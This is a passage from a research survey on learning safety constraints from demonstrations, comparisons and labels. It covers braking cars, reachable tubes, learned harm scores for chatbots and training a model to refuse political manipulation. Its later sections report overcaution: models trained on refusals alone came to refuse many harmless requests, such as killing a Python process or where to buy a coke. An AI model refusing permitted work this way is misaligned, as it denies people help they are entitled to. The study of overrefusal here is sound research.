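The learner can avoid the ambiguity if it knows enough about the reward to rule out such changes in advance. In a 36-cell grid, researchers learned rewards from an expert acting under two limits, then removed the limits. When they allowed rewards only in the 20 border cells, the learned reward led to almost exactly the right behavior. When they allowed rewards in any cell, the learned policy scored 0.0017 below the best possible. Two versions that ignored the limits during learning scored 0.29 and 0.59 below it.

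Watching the expert in several environments can also remove the ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. Their algorithm, which chooses the dynamics for the next demonstration, needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. However, their analysis covers only rewards, not safety constraints.

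### When a learned penalty is too small

Learning a penalty is still appealing because it is simpler than learning a constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for a learner that knows the reward. One method infers a cost function that the robot must obey. The other infers a *reward correction*, an amount added to the known reward so that the expert's behavior becomes optimal. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the constraint by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

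The extra data can be worthwhile if the robot will move to another environment. In the paper's worked example, a robot crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 10. The direct route leads through a forbidden cell, and the expert goes around it. With γ = 0.7, a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell gives these values at the point where the routes split:

- direct route: −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9
- detour: 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.401

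The robot takes the detour, as the expert did. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves on the way are unreliable. The direct route is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and the detour only 4.046, so the robot enters the forbidden cell.

Doubling the reward would have been enough to cause this, even with reliable moves. The demonstration only shows that the penalty must be greater than about 2.5, but a penalty of about 5 is needed to keep the robot out when the goal is worth 20. A hard constraint would still keep it out, as it would have at the wall in Chou and colleagues' grid.

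Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four larger grids. The reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 during learning to between 2 and 15 afterward, and the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 percent. In these new environments, the learned corrections led to unsafe policies, while the learned constraints led to safe ones that earned about as much reward as the expert. The simpler method, learning corrections, had performed just as well in earlier experiments, but those tested it only in the environment where it learned.

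The guarantee for learned constraints covers only behavior that would have earned the expert more in the old environment and that is still forbidden in the new one. It also requires a hard constraint. If the threshold is positive, the robot may take some actions that the learned cost function penalizes, and a change in the dynamics can make a forbidden policy appear to stay within the threshold. Even with a positive threshold, the learned cost function works better than a reward correction when only the rewards change.

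## A car that cannot stop at once

A robot on a grid can usually turn away in the last cell before a forbidden one, but a fast car needs room to stop, so a careful driver brakes long before reaching a tree. Someone who watches only careful drivers never sees a car speeding toward a tree from ten meters away, so they can't tell whether the rule forbids that situation or only the crash that would follow. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under idealized conditions, inverse constraint learning produces a constraint that excludes both.

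### Failure and certain failure

The *failure set* F contains the states that violate the constraint, such as every state in which the car touches the tree. A state includes the car's speed and heading as well as its position. The *backward reachable tube* of F contains every state from which the car will end up in F whatever the driver does:

BRT(F) = { s : under every policy, a car that starts in s enters F at some time t ≥ 0 }

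Since t can be zero, F is itself part of the tube. If wind or ice can disturb the car, the definition assumes the worst possible disturbance. (Some researchers use the term in the opposite sense. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025), the tube contains the safe states, from which a controller can reach a target without violating a constraint.)

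Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree and the driver can brake but not steer. Let d be the distance to the tree, v the speed and a the strongest deceleration the brakes allow. Under full braking, the car travels another v²/2a before it stops, so:

- F = { (d, v) : d ≤ 0 }
- BRT(F) = { (d, v) : d ≤ v²/2a }

The table shows how far the tube extends from the tree.

| Speed | Brakes of 8 m/s² | Brakes of 4 m/s² | Brakes of 2 m/s² |
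|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m | 225 m |

Halving the deceleration doubles the stopping distance at every speed but doesn't change the failure set. For a stationary car, the tube and the failure set are the same.

The complicated rule about gaps between merging cars in the survey by Liu and colleagues may be partly an example of this. A simple rule against hitting the car ahead would explain much of it, since cars need more room to stop at higher speeds and on wet roads.

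### Two rules that produce the same driving

Suppose one driver maximizes a reward without ever entering F, and another maximizes the same reward without ever entering the tube. The paper's lemma states that both have the same optimal policies. The proof is short:

- F is part of the tube, so a policy that never enters the tube never enters F.
- A car in the tube is bound to enter F, so a policy that never enters F never enters the tube.

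The two rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, and the best of these are the same for any reward. The same is true of every rule in between, which forbids all of F and some of the rest of the tube. So watching a driver perform new tasks can't show which of these rules the driver obeys, although new prices did reveal more of the solvent plant's limits.

The lemma assumes that the drive lasts long enough for the crash to happen. If each task ended after two seconds, a driver who cared only about the reward in that time could finish at full speed just in front of the tree.

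Labels could separate the rules, but someone would have to say whether a car moving at 20 m/s, ten meters from the tree, is already violating the constraint. The answer wouldn't change how anyone should drive that car, but it matters if the same rule will later apply to a car with different brakes.

### What the learning algorithm returns

The theorem concerns an idealized first round of the game that Kim and colleagues designed:

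1. The learner starts with a constraint that forbids nothing. Its objective includes a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some probability, including the crashes.
2. The expert has the same bonus but obeys the true constraint. It never enters the tube, and it visits every state outside the tube with some probability.
3. The constraint player finds the best possible classifier for telling the learner's states from the expert's.

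The classifier gives each state s the score

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit s. Inside the tube, ρ_E(s) is zero and the score is infinite. Outside the tube, both numbers are positive and the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the tube.

This assumes that the expert visits every safe state. The classifier forbids any safe state that the expert skips, just as the robot learned from toast-making alone to avoid the sink. The paper acknowledges that one expert will rarely cover the whole safe region, so it extends the theorem to several tasks with the same dynamics and constraint. The experts then only have to cover the region together.

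Even with many tasks, the learned constraint matches the tube only if some driver brakes at the last possible moment. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² but the drivers, for comfort, never exceed 4 m/s². Their demonstrations then never include the states from which only harder braking could avoid the tree. At 20 m/s, the learned constraint forbids everything within 50 meters of the tree, although the tube extends only 25 meters.

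*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) reports a similar effect of missing coverage. In the simplest test, the robot could stop anywhere, so the tube was just the obstacle. The learned constraint included the obstacle but also forbade areas far from it, because all the demonstrations passed close to the obstacle.

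### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The car has a base speed of 0.6, which the driver can change by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the sluggish one. The same numbers limit how fast each version can turn. A disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally.

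These numbers explain why the two versions have different tubes. The agile car, when facing an obstacle, can back away at 0.9, faster than any disturbance can push it forward. The sluggish car can back away at only 0.1, so if it gets too close, it may hit the obstacle before it can turn around.

Each task was to drive between two points around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations for each car. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on each set and computed the true tubes separately, on a grid of eight million states.

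The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, and the sluggish car's tube was larger. For both cars, the learned constraint looked similar to the tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations didn't cover well.

The numerical evidence is harder to interpret. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for both cars, averaged over three runs. But according to the caption, these measures compare the learned region with the failure set. If the caption is right, high precision for the sluggish car would count against the theorem, because the learned region should include many states outside the failure set. The size of the learned region also depends on a cutoff. The network's output ranged from −1 to 1, and the researchers drew the region where it exceeded 0.6.

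Yang and Sibai ran a more practical test. They used a learned constraint to label simulated trajectories, then trained *safety filters* on the labels. A safety filter changes a controller's action as little as possible when the action would take the system out of the safe region. Yang and Sibai compared these filters with filters trained on correct labels.

| System | Failures with learned labels | Failures with correct labels |
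|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Four-rotor aircraft | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The learned labels worked well for the pendulum, where the learned constraint also marked most of the states that lead to failure. They worked much worse for the aircraft, which has six state variables and had only 60 demonstrations. Part of the gap came from a shortcut that sped up training. Without it, the failure rate fell to 9.3 percent. Yang and Sibai also report that performance was highly sensitive to the cutoff, which they set separately for each system. They used each filter only on the system it came from, so they didn't test what happens when the dynamics change.

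### Moving the constraint to another car

If the learned constraint is a tube, it contains information about the car that produced the demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues compare it to a value function, which estimates how much reward a robot can still earn from each state. A value function makes it easier to find a good policy, but it depends on the robot's dynamics, so it is harder to transfer than the reward. The effect of transferring a tube to another car depends on which of the two is more agile.

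A constraint learned from a sluggish car forbids too much when applied to a more agile one. Suppose the first car can brake at 4 m/s² and the second at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the constraint requires the second car to start braking 50 meters from the tree, although 25 would be enough. The constraint can also make a task impossible. If the second car joins the road at that speed 40 meters from the tree, it violates the constraint from the start.

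Little is lost when a constraint learned from an agile car is transferred to a sluggish one. If the first car is so agile that its tube equals the failure set, the second car receives the true constraint. By the lemma, the second car's best policy is then the same as if it had learned its own tube.

The paper also considers a first car that is only moderately agile, so that its tube is larger than the failure set. It mistakenly concludes that this constraint makes a sluggish car too cautious. The first car's tube contains the failure set and lies inside the sluggish car's tube, so it is one of the rules in between, which permit the same policies. In the braking example, the car with brakes of 4 m/s² already has to stay more than v²/8 from the tree, so a rule learned from the car with better brakes, which only requires more than v²/16, adds no restriction.

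The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about transfer from agile to sluggish, warning that the sluggish robot would probably enter unsafe regions while learning a policy. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different uses of the constraint. The lemma applies to a policy that already accounts for the whole future, but a robot that learns by trial and error may have to crash before it finds such a policy.

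A filter that checks only the next moment has the same problem. If it uses the constraint from the car with better brakes, it lets the weaker car continue at 20 m/s until the tree is 25 meters away. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the tree at about 14 m/s. With the weaker car's tube, the filter would have intervened at 50 meters. The failure set is therefore easier to transfer, but the tube is more useful to a monitor that can't look ahead.

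Earlier experiments showed little sign of this problem. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020) learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two others, a point-shaped robot and a four-legged one with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. The disabled robot was presumably less agile than the original, so that transfer was in the easier direction. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly use agile systems, whose tubes are hard to distinguish from the failure set.

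### Separating the obstacle from the car

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all these constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their overlap does too. One machine may be unable to avoid failure from a state that another can escape, and a demonstration by the second machine would show that the state isn't a failure in itself. The researchers leave this to future work.

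Taking the overlap works only if the machines are agile enough, or agile in different ways. With brakes of 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the overlap is just the tube of the car with the best brakes, so the other two cars add nothing. Adding a car that can swerve could help, because it can escape from some states where no brakes are strong enough. States from which no machine can escape stay in the overlap.

Combining constraints in this way makes it less likely that a safe area is forbidden by mistake, because one machine's demonstrations may cover an area that another's miss. But the combined constraint also permits any dangerous state that even one of the learned constraints permits. If ten constraints each wrongly permit 2 percent of the failure set, and their errors are independent, the combined constraint wrongly permits about 18 percent.

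The paper also suggests learning the constraint over features that don't depend on the dynamics. In the braking example, the learner could consider only rules of the form "stay more than k meters from the tree". Any driver can creep up to the tree, however weak the brakes are. A driver who stops 10 centimeters away rules out every k of 10 centimeters or more, so the remaining rules forbid almost exactly the failure set.

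This assumes that the intended constraint doesn't depend on speed. Suppose the rule is to pass a school at no more than 10 m/s, and a driver passes it at 8 m/s. A learner that uses only position will treat the road past the school as allowed at any speed. Qadri and colleagues add a second condition, that the new machine must be able to match the expert's behavior as measured by the chosen features.

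Lindner and colleagues have some evidence for the approach. In their grid worlds, the true and learned constraints limited how often a robot could visit the same cells. The meaning of such a limit doesn't depend on how the robot moves, and the learned constraints still led to safe policies after the researchers changed the dynamics, while a method that imitated the experts became unsafe.

The method by Zhang and colleagues, which looks for better versions of the expert's path, might avoid the tube in another way. It changes only a few steps at a time and adds the reward during those steps to an estimate of the reward still to come. In the underlying lemma, the reward still to come is minus infinity if the robot has no permitted way to continue. A version that speeds toward the tree and ends just before the crash therefore never counts as better than the expert's path. Only a version that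 violates the constraint during the changed steps can count as better, so the method could find the failure set instead of the tube.

In practice the distinction is less clear. The method estimates future reward from the experts' results, and the experts never entered a hopeless state, so its estimates for such states may be far too high. When a changed path looks better, training also raises the average score of all the path's states, including those before the violation.

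The researchers tested the method in four simulated mazes. They measured how much the learned and true forbidden regions overlap by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The overlap averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also used data from potentially unsafe behavior. But they measured it for a robot at rest, where the tube and the failure set are the same, so the score doesn't show which of the two the method learned.

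## A language model's harm score learned from comparisons and labels

Engineers can measure how far a car is from a tree, but no instrument measures how harmful a chatbot's answer is, so developers rely on human judgment. Raters say which of two answers is more harmful, and a neural network learns to give every answer a harm score that agrees with their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harm score below a limit. However, the comparisons can determine the differences between scores without determining where that limit belongs.

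### A ranking without a boundary

Most researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If C(a) is the harm score of answer a, then:

P(a rater calls a worse than b) = σ(C(a) − C(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being called worse. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 82 percent when the scores differ by 1.5, and to 95 percent when they differ by 3.

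Suppose three answers to the same question have scores of 2, 0.5 and −1, and the chatbot may not give an answer with a score above 0. We can subtract 1 from every score without changing the differences between them.

| Answer | Score | Verdict | Score after subtracting 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | forbidden | 1 | forbidden |
| Second | 0.5 | forbidden | −0.5 | allowed |
| Third | −1 | allowed | −2 | allowed |

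Both sets of scores predict the same choices by the raters, so no number of comparisons can show whether the second answer is acceptable.

Statisticians remove this ambiguity with a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero, which would make them 1.5, 0 and −1.5 here. The scores are then unique, but zero is only their average, so they would be the same even if the raters found all three answers appalling.

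In practice, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change any of these comparisons. For example, suppose two answers about building a bomb have scores of 5 and 3, and two answers about baking bread have scores of −3 and −5. Both pairs differ by 2, so the comparisons look alike even though the first pair is dangerous and the second is harmless.

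A neural network tends to give similar prompts similar constants, but this comes from its design, not from the raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Raters could provide these connections by comparing answers to different prompts, which would leave a single unknown constant.

The constants don't matter if the developers subtract a fixed multiple of the harm score from a helpfulness score. A constant for a prompt then changes the total for every answer to that prompt equally, so the best answer stays the best. Comparisons are therefore enough for trading harm against helpfulness, but a constraint also needs a boundary. (Even the differences depend on the model of the rater. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate what raters value from their attention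 and default choices.)

### One label per answer

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a remedy for language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that score well according to people's judgments. In this version, raters first label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The raters then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

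For a pair in which a is the worse answer, the harm score is trained to minimize:

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a) · C(a)) − log σ(s(b) · C(b))

Here s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the worse answer's score above the other's. The remaining terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and the scores of safe answers below it.

Dai and colleagues show that a label works like a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary, with a score of 0. Every prompt has such an answer, so labels can determine each prompt's constant. For answers with scores of 2, 0.5 and −1, the model predicts that 88, 62 and 27 percent of raters would call them unsafe. Subtracting 1 from each score lowers the predictions to 73, 38 and 12 percent, so with enough labels we could tell which scores are right.

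If raters always agree, we learn less from their labels. We learn only that the first two answers score above zero and the third does not, which stays true if we raise every score by as much as 1 or lower every score by any amount less than 0.5. Such a shift could still change the verdict on a fourth answer. Labeling answers close to the boundary narrows the range of shifts that fit the labels.

The researchers trained a chatbot in three rounds. On test data, the harm score ranked 74 to 76 percent of pairs correctly and classified 85 to 96 percent of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. This result reflects the whole method, but another test suggests that the comparisons contributed. When the researchers replaced the harm score with the output of a classifier trained only on labels, harmlessness improved much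 less. Labels don't show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so they provide less guidance on how to improve.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method but trains the harm score without the labels. It adds a statistical test that accepts a chatbot only if there is high confidence that its average harm score is below a limit. With a limit of 0, none of 30 trials returned a chatbot whose average harm score exceeded the limit.

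This guarantee applies to the learned score, and comparisons alone can't show whether raters would set the limit at 0 or at some other score. In a further experiment with one trial, the researchers tried five limits. The original method produced a chatbot that counted as safe at limits of 0, −4 and −7 but unsafe at −9 and −12, while theirs counted as safe at all five.

### When the size of the score matters

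Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a score of at most 0. This is hard to enforce, so their training limits the average instead. A chatbot that gives the first answer one time in three and the third answer otherwise has an average score of exactly 0, so it meets the limit even though one in three of its answers is unsafe.

An average also depends on how large the scores are, so it can be wrong even when every answer is on the correct side of zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies this problem mainly in robots, where one collision often leads to others and a few runs can be extremely harmful. Suppose nine runs have a true score of −1 and the tenth has a score of 15. The average is 0.6, so the robot violates the constraint. If a learned score gives the tenth run 3 instead of 15 and leaves the others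 at −1, it still ranks and labels all ten runs correctly, but the average is −0.6 and the robot appears to satisfy the constraint.

Comparisons barely help correct this error. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will identify the worse run 98 percent of the time if the gap is 4, and almost always if it is 16. Li and colleagues assume that feedback contains no errors, in which case comparisons reveal only which run is worse.

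They therefore add a *dead zone*, which pushes the scores of unsafe runs above a positive number δ instead of merely above zero. The table compares their full method with one that uses the standard Bradley-Terry model and one that uses the true costs.

| Navigation task | Limit on average cost | True costs known | Standard model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
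| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in five of the paper's six robot tasks, while the new method stayed below it in all six. In a small test on a language model, an AI judge rated the new method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's.

The dead zone adds an assumption about how bad unsafe runs are. A δ of 1 worked well, but a δ of 2 made the robot too cautious. During training, the method adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labeled share. Matching the shares doesn't determine the size of the scores either, since exactly one run is unsafe under both sets of scores in the ten-run example.

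More detailed labels can determine the size. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study scores for answer quality. They assume that opinions of each answer follow a bell curve with mean r and spread s. If both can vary between answers, comparisons don't determine the zero point, and they don't determine the unit of measurement either, because doubling every r and s changes no prediction. They prove that labels at two thresholds are enough to find r and s. For example, if 84 percent of opinions place an answer above 0 and 50 percent place it above 1, then r and s are both 1.

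But in their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, and the thresholds were percentiles of those models' scores. These labels can set the scale, but they don't show what people find acceptable.

Comparisons and labels can also have separate roles during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is meant to keep every version of a model within the constraint, including versions that exist only to collect feedback. The method compares answers from the current model with answers from slightly altered copies to learn which changes reduce harm. Labels on individual answers show how close the model is to violating the constraint, which determines how large the next change can be. In a simulation and a language-model task, the method satisfied the constraint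 throughout training. A standard method came closer to the best achievable reward but repeatedly violated the constraint. The new method's safety guarantee requires a starting model already known to be safe.

*MAVRL* (2026) uses a grid world to illustrate how different kinds of feedback complement each other. Stop signals identified unsafe areas but gave little guidance on what to do elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could overrate places that the agent often passed through. A model trained on stop signals, comparisons, demonstrations and ratings closely reconstructed the true reward.

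### Raters with different goals

In Safe RLHF, raters judge harm and helpfulness separately, but many datasets contain only overall preferences. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider raters who share a safety rule but want different things, such as a fast robot or a slow one. Each rater's choices are based on a personal reward minus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step.

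This split isn't unique. If all raters like smooth movements, that preference could count as part of each rater's personal goals or as part of what they share. But a large enough penalty determines how raters compare safe and unsafe runs. Suppose a run has 10 steps and the personal reward for each is between −1 and 1. Personal rewards can then differ by at most 20 between two runs. If the penalty K is above 20, every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a single score learned from unlimited comparisons also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

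The comparisons still don't show where in this ranking the unsafe runs begin. Within the safe runs, the score may also reflect the goals of whichever group supplied the most data. The paper proves that a group's ranking becomes the learned ranking if the group supplies more than a certain share of the data. For example, suppose there are 100 runs, and the largest group places at least 50 others between any two whose order raters disagree about. That group then determines the whole ranking if it supplies more than 66 percent of the comparisons.

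Lin and Brown group raters by their choices, learn behaviors that suit each group, and let the robot combine only these behaviors in a new task. They therefore don't have to separate safety from personal goals. Lindner and colleagues similarly permitted only mixtures of safe demonstrations.

The researchers generated preferences from known rewards in six simulated environments. Robots that pursued only the new task's reward committed many violations. When the robots also used a score learned from the mixed preferences, with equal weight, they committed 95 percent fewer violations and earned 82 percent as much reward as a method that knew the safety rule. Two versions of Lin and Brown's method cut violations by 97 and 98 percent and earned 93 and 92 percent as much reward as the method that knew the rule.

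The difference was larger when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The combined score's average results became clearly worse, while the new method's barely changed. But when comparisons about safety alone were available, simply adding a score learned from them worked at least as well as the new method. So asking raters about safety separately, as Safe RLHF does, is still useful.

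### Labels alone and the safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use only safe and unsafe labels, but they try to learn several constraints at once. They start from the model's internal representation of a text, a list of numbers that the network computes at one of its layers. An encoder converts this list into 16,384 features, written f. Each constraint k is a linear limit on the features:

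φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

The texts that satisfy every limit form a *polytope*, a region with flat faces, much like the solvent plant's permitted plans. Each face stands for one constraint, and the method learns both the direction φₖ and the threshold ξₖ. It does so by minimizing a loss with two main parts:

- For a safe text, add max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ) over all faces k.
- For an unsafe text, add max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z) for one assigned face z.

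The loss is zero when every safe text is inside all the faces by a margin of at least κ, and every unsafe text is outside its assigned face by the same margin. Further terms limit the size of φ and push most features toward zero.

An unsafe label doesn't identify which constraint the text violates, just as a forbidden path through the grid world didn't identify which cell was off limits. The algorithm therefore has to choose a face for each unsafe text. It first assigns each text to the face it violates most, then moves randomly chosen texts to other faces they violate until the assignments are varied enough. With 50 faces, the target is the variety that an even spread over about seven faces would give, so the number of faces in use partly reflects this target.

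The researchers tested the method on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 labeled texts in 14 categories of harm. They compared it with an ordinary neural classifier of almost the same size. The table shows accuracy across all categories combined.

| Language model | One face | Polytope | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
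| Qwen2-1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

On a second dataset, of replies to adversarial prompts, the polytope was 84 to 91 percent accurate and the neural classifier 88 to 97 percent. The polytope's slightly lower accuracy as a monitor might be acceptable if its faces revealed the separate rules behind the labels.

The labels don't determine how many faces there should be. Suppose we score texts for violence and for privacy violations. Safe texts score between 0 and 1 on both scales, and unsafe texts score at least 3 on one of them. Two separate limits of 2 classify every text correctly, but so does a single limit of 2.5 on the sum. A label on a text that scores 1.5 on both scales would decide between these rules, because only the second forbids it. But other arrangements of faces would still fit the labels, since one can always add a face that no text in the data violates. Chen and colleagues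 found that many of their faces were rarely violated during training.

The encoder makes the count even less meaningful. A face is flat in terms of the encoder's features but can correspond to a curved boundary in the original representation, so one face may do the work of several. In the animal-abuse category, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 60 percent with one face to 93 percent with 50. For Qwen2-1.5B, one face was best, at 93.5 percent. The human labels were the same, so the best number of faces depended on the language model and the training procedure. (Comparisons with Ministral-8B are less reliable. In eight of the 14 categories, its polytope accuracy and standard deviation are identical to Llama2-7B's, which suggests a copying error.)

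The researchers didn't use the category labels in training. Afterward, they interpreted each face by measuring how closely its violations matched each category and how its response changed when they masked certain words. One face responded mainly to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping, which is evidence that the faces capture recognizable differences between harmful texts. However, other faces responded to several concepts.

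The faces' meanings also changed with the method's design. Without the encoder, the faces became much less specialized, and one was strongly associated with eight categories. Both versions learned from the same safe and unsafe labels, so those labels can't have determined what each face meant. The category labels contain some of the missing information. If training required texts about privacy violations to violate a particular face, that face would at least have a meaning people had chosen in advance.

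## Teaching a model to refuse political manipulation but not politics

Many companies need a model to help with some requests on a subject and refuse others. A civics tutor, for example, should explain how a party won an election but refuse to write propaganda for it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach such a rule to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. The intended constraint forbids political persuasion, propaganda, targeted manipulation and incitement, but allows factual questions about the same events. Llama Guard 3, a common safety monitor, couldn't have supplied this boundary because its elections category covers only false information about how elections work.

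### Building the examples

An automated pipeline generated about 40,000 harmful prompts. It divided politics into subtopics, listed points that someone might want to push, and phrased requests in the voices of 38 personas, from moderates to several kinds of radicals.

Each prompt needed a refusal for the model to learn from. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to refuse, and WildGuard, a classifier, checked whether the response was a refusal. After one attempt, 8,009 prompts, or about 20 percent, had no accepted refusal. Dropping them might have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried with stronger instructions until 79 prompts still lacked one.

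They also built three kinds of harmless examples:

- **General requests** came from an existing dataset. One version kept the dataset's answers, and another replaced them with Qwen3-8B's own answers, which WildGuard checked.
- **FakeHarm** contains 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about "targeted killing" for a paper on international relations. WildGuard had to judge the prompt harmless and the response a real answer.
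- **Matched pairs** each contain two prompts about the same event or institution, one to refuse and one to answer. One harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the Australian Border Force enforced a refugee policy maliciously and deserves condemnation. Its benign partner asks what role the agency played in implementing the policy.

The generator was meant to produce a clear violation in 40 percent of the pairs, a borderline one in another 40 percent and a mixture in the rest. The researchers made the 1,539 test pairs from a separate set of harmful prompts.

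The model learned to reproduce the refusals to harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, the training objective kept its output close to the original model's.

### What refusals alone teach

Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 9.47 percent of 6,000 test prompts that asked for political manipulation. After four training passes through only the harmful examples, it refused 84.75 percent. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests also fell, from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, although all the training prompts were about politics.

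But the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests, a problem that researchers call *overrefusal*. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. One type uses violent verbs with harmless targets, as in "kill a Python process". Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as "kill a person". These are included to identify models that do well on the safe prompts only because they answer everything. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38 percent of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6 percent in part. It declined to say where to buy a can of coke, for example. Röttger and colleagues concluded that such models react too strongly to particular words.

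Qwen3-8B refused 2 percent of the 250 safe XSTest prompts before training and 74 percent (185) afterward. Several rules would fit the harmful examples equally well.

| Candidate constraint | Request for propaganda | Factual question about the same event | Question about killing a Python process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse political manipulation (intended) | refuse | answer | answer |
| Refuse politics | refuse | refuse | answer |
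| Refuse political manipulation and anything that sounds violent | refuse | answer | refuse |
| Refuse everything | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The harmful examples cover only the first column, so all four rules are consistent with them. Unacceptable examples alone can't show that a learned constraint is too strict, just as acceptable examples alone can't show that it is too lax.

"Refuse politics" can't explain the XSTest result, since most XSTest prompts have nothing to do with politics. In two longer runs on harmful examples alone, the model refused an average of 96 percent of the harmful prompts in the test pairs and 64 percent of the benign ones, so it didn't learn "refuse everything" either. When several rules fit the examples, the model's earlier training also affects which one it learns.

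The low rate of unsafe responses is weak evidence that the model learned to recognize harm in general, because a model that refuses most sensitive-sounding requests would also do well on those three tests.

### Adding the benign halves

In a separate experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues started from the refusals that Qwen3-8B produced on the first attempt and compared training with and without about 5,000 benign halves of matched pairs. Each benign half contradicts the rules "refuse politics" and "refuse everything".

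| Response to the 1,539 test pairs | Without benign halves | With benign halves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals of benign prompts | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Correct refusals of harmful prompts | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer benign prompts but also answered 64 more harmful ones. The consistent set doesn't explain the additional harmful answers, because a correctly labeled benign prompt never contradicts the intended constraint. But training a neural network does more than eliminate exact rules that contradict the examples. Training it to answer one prompt also makes it more likely to answer similar ones, and the harmful prompt in each pair is designed to resemble the benign one.

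The researchers repeated the comparison on a second model, using benign halves whose responses WildGuard had checked. Both models had also been trained on general requests.

| Model | Wrongful refusals, benign halves | Correct refusals, harmful halves | Wrongful refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

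The benign halves barely changed XSTest results in either model. This fits the consistent set, because factual questions about politics don't contradict a rule against anything that sounds violent. FakeHarm's prompts do contradict it, and adding them reduced refusals on XSTest. But FakeHarm's 18 prompt types include all ten of XSTest's, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of harmless prompts.

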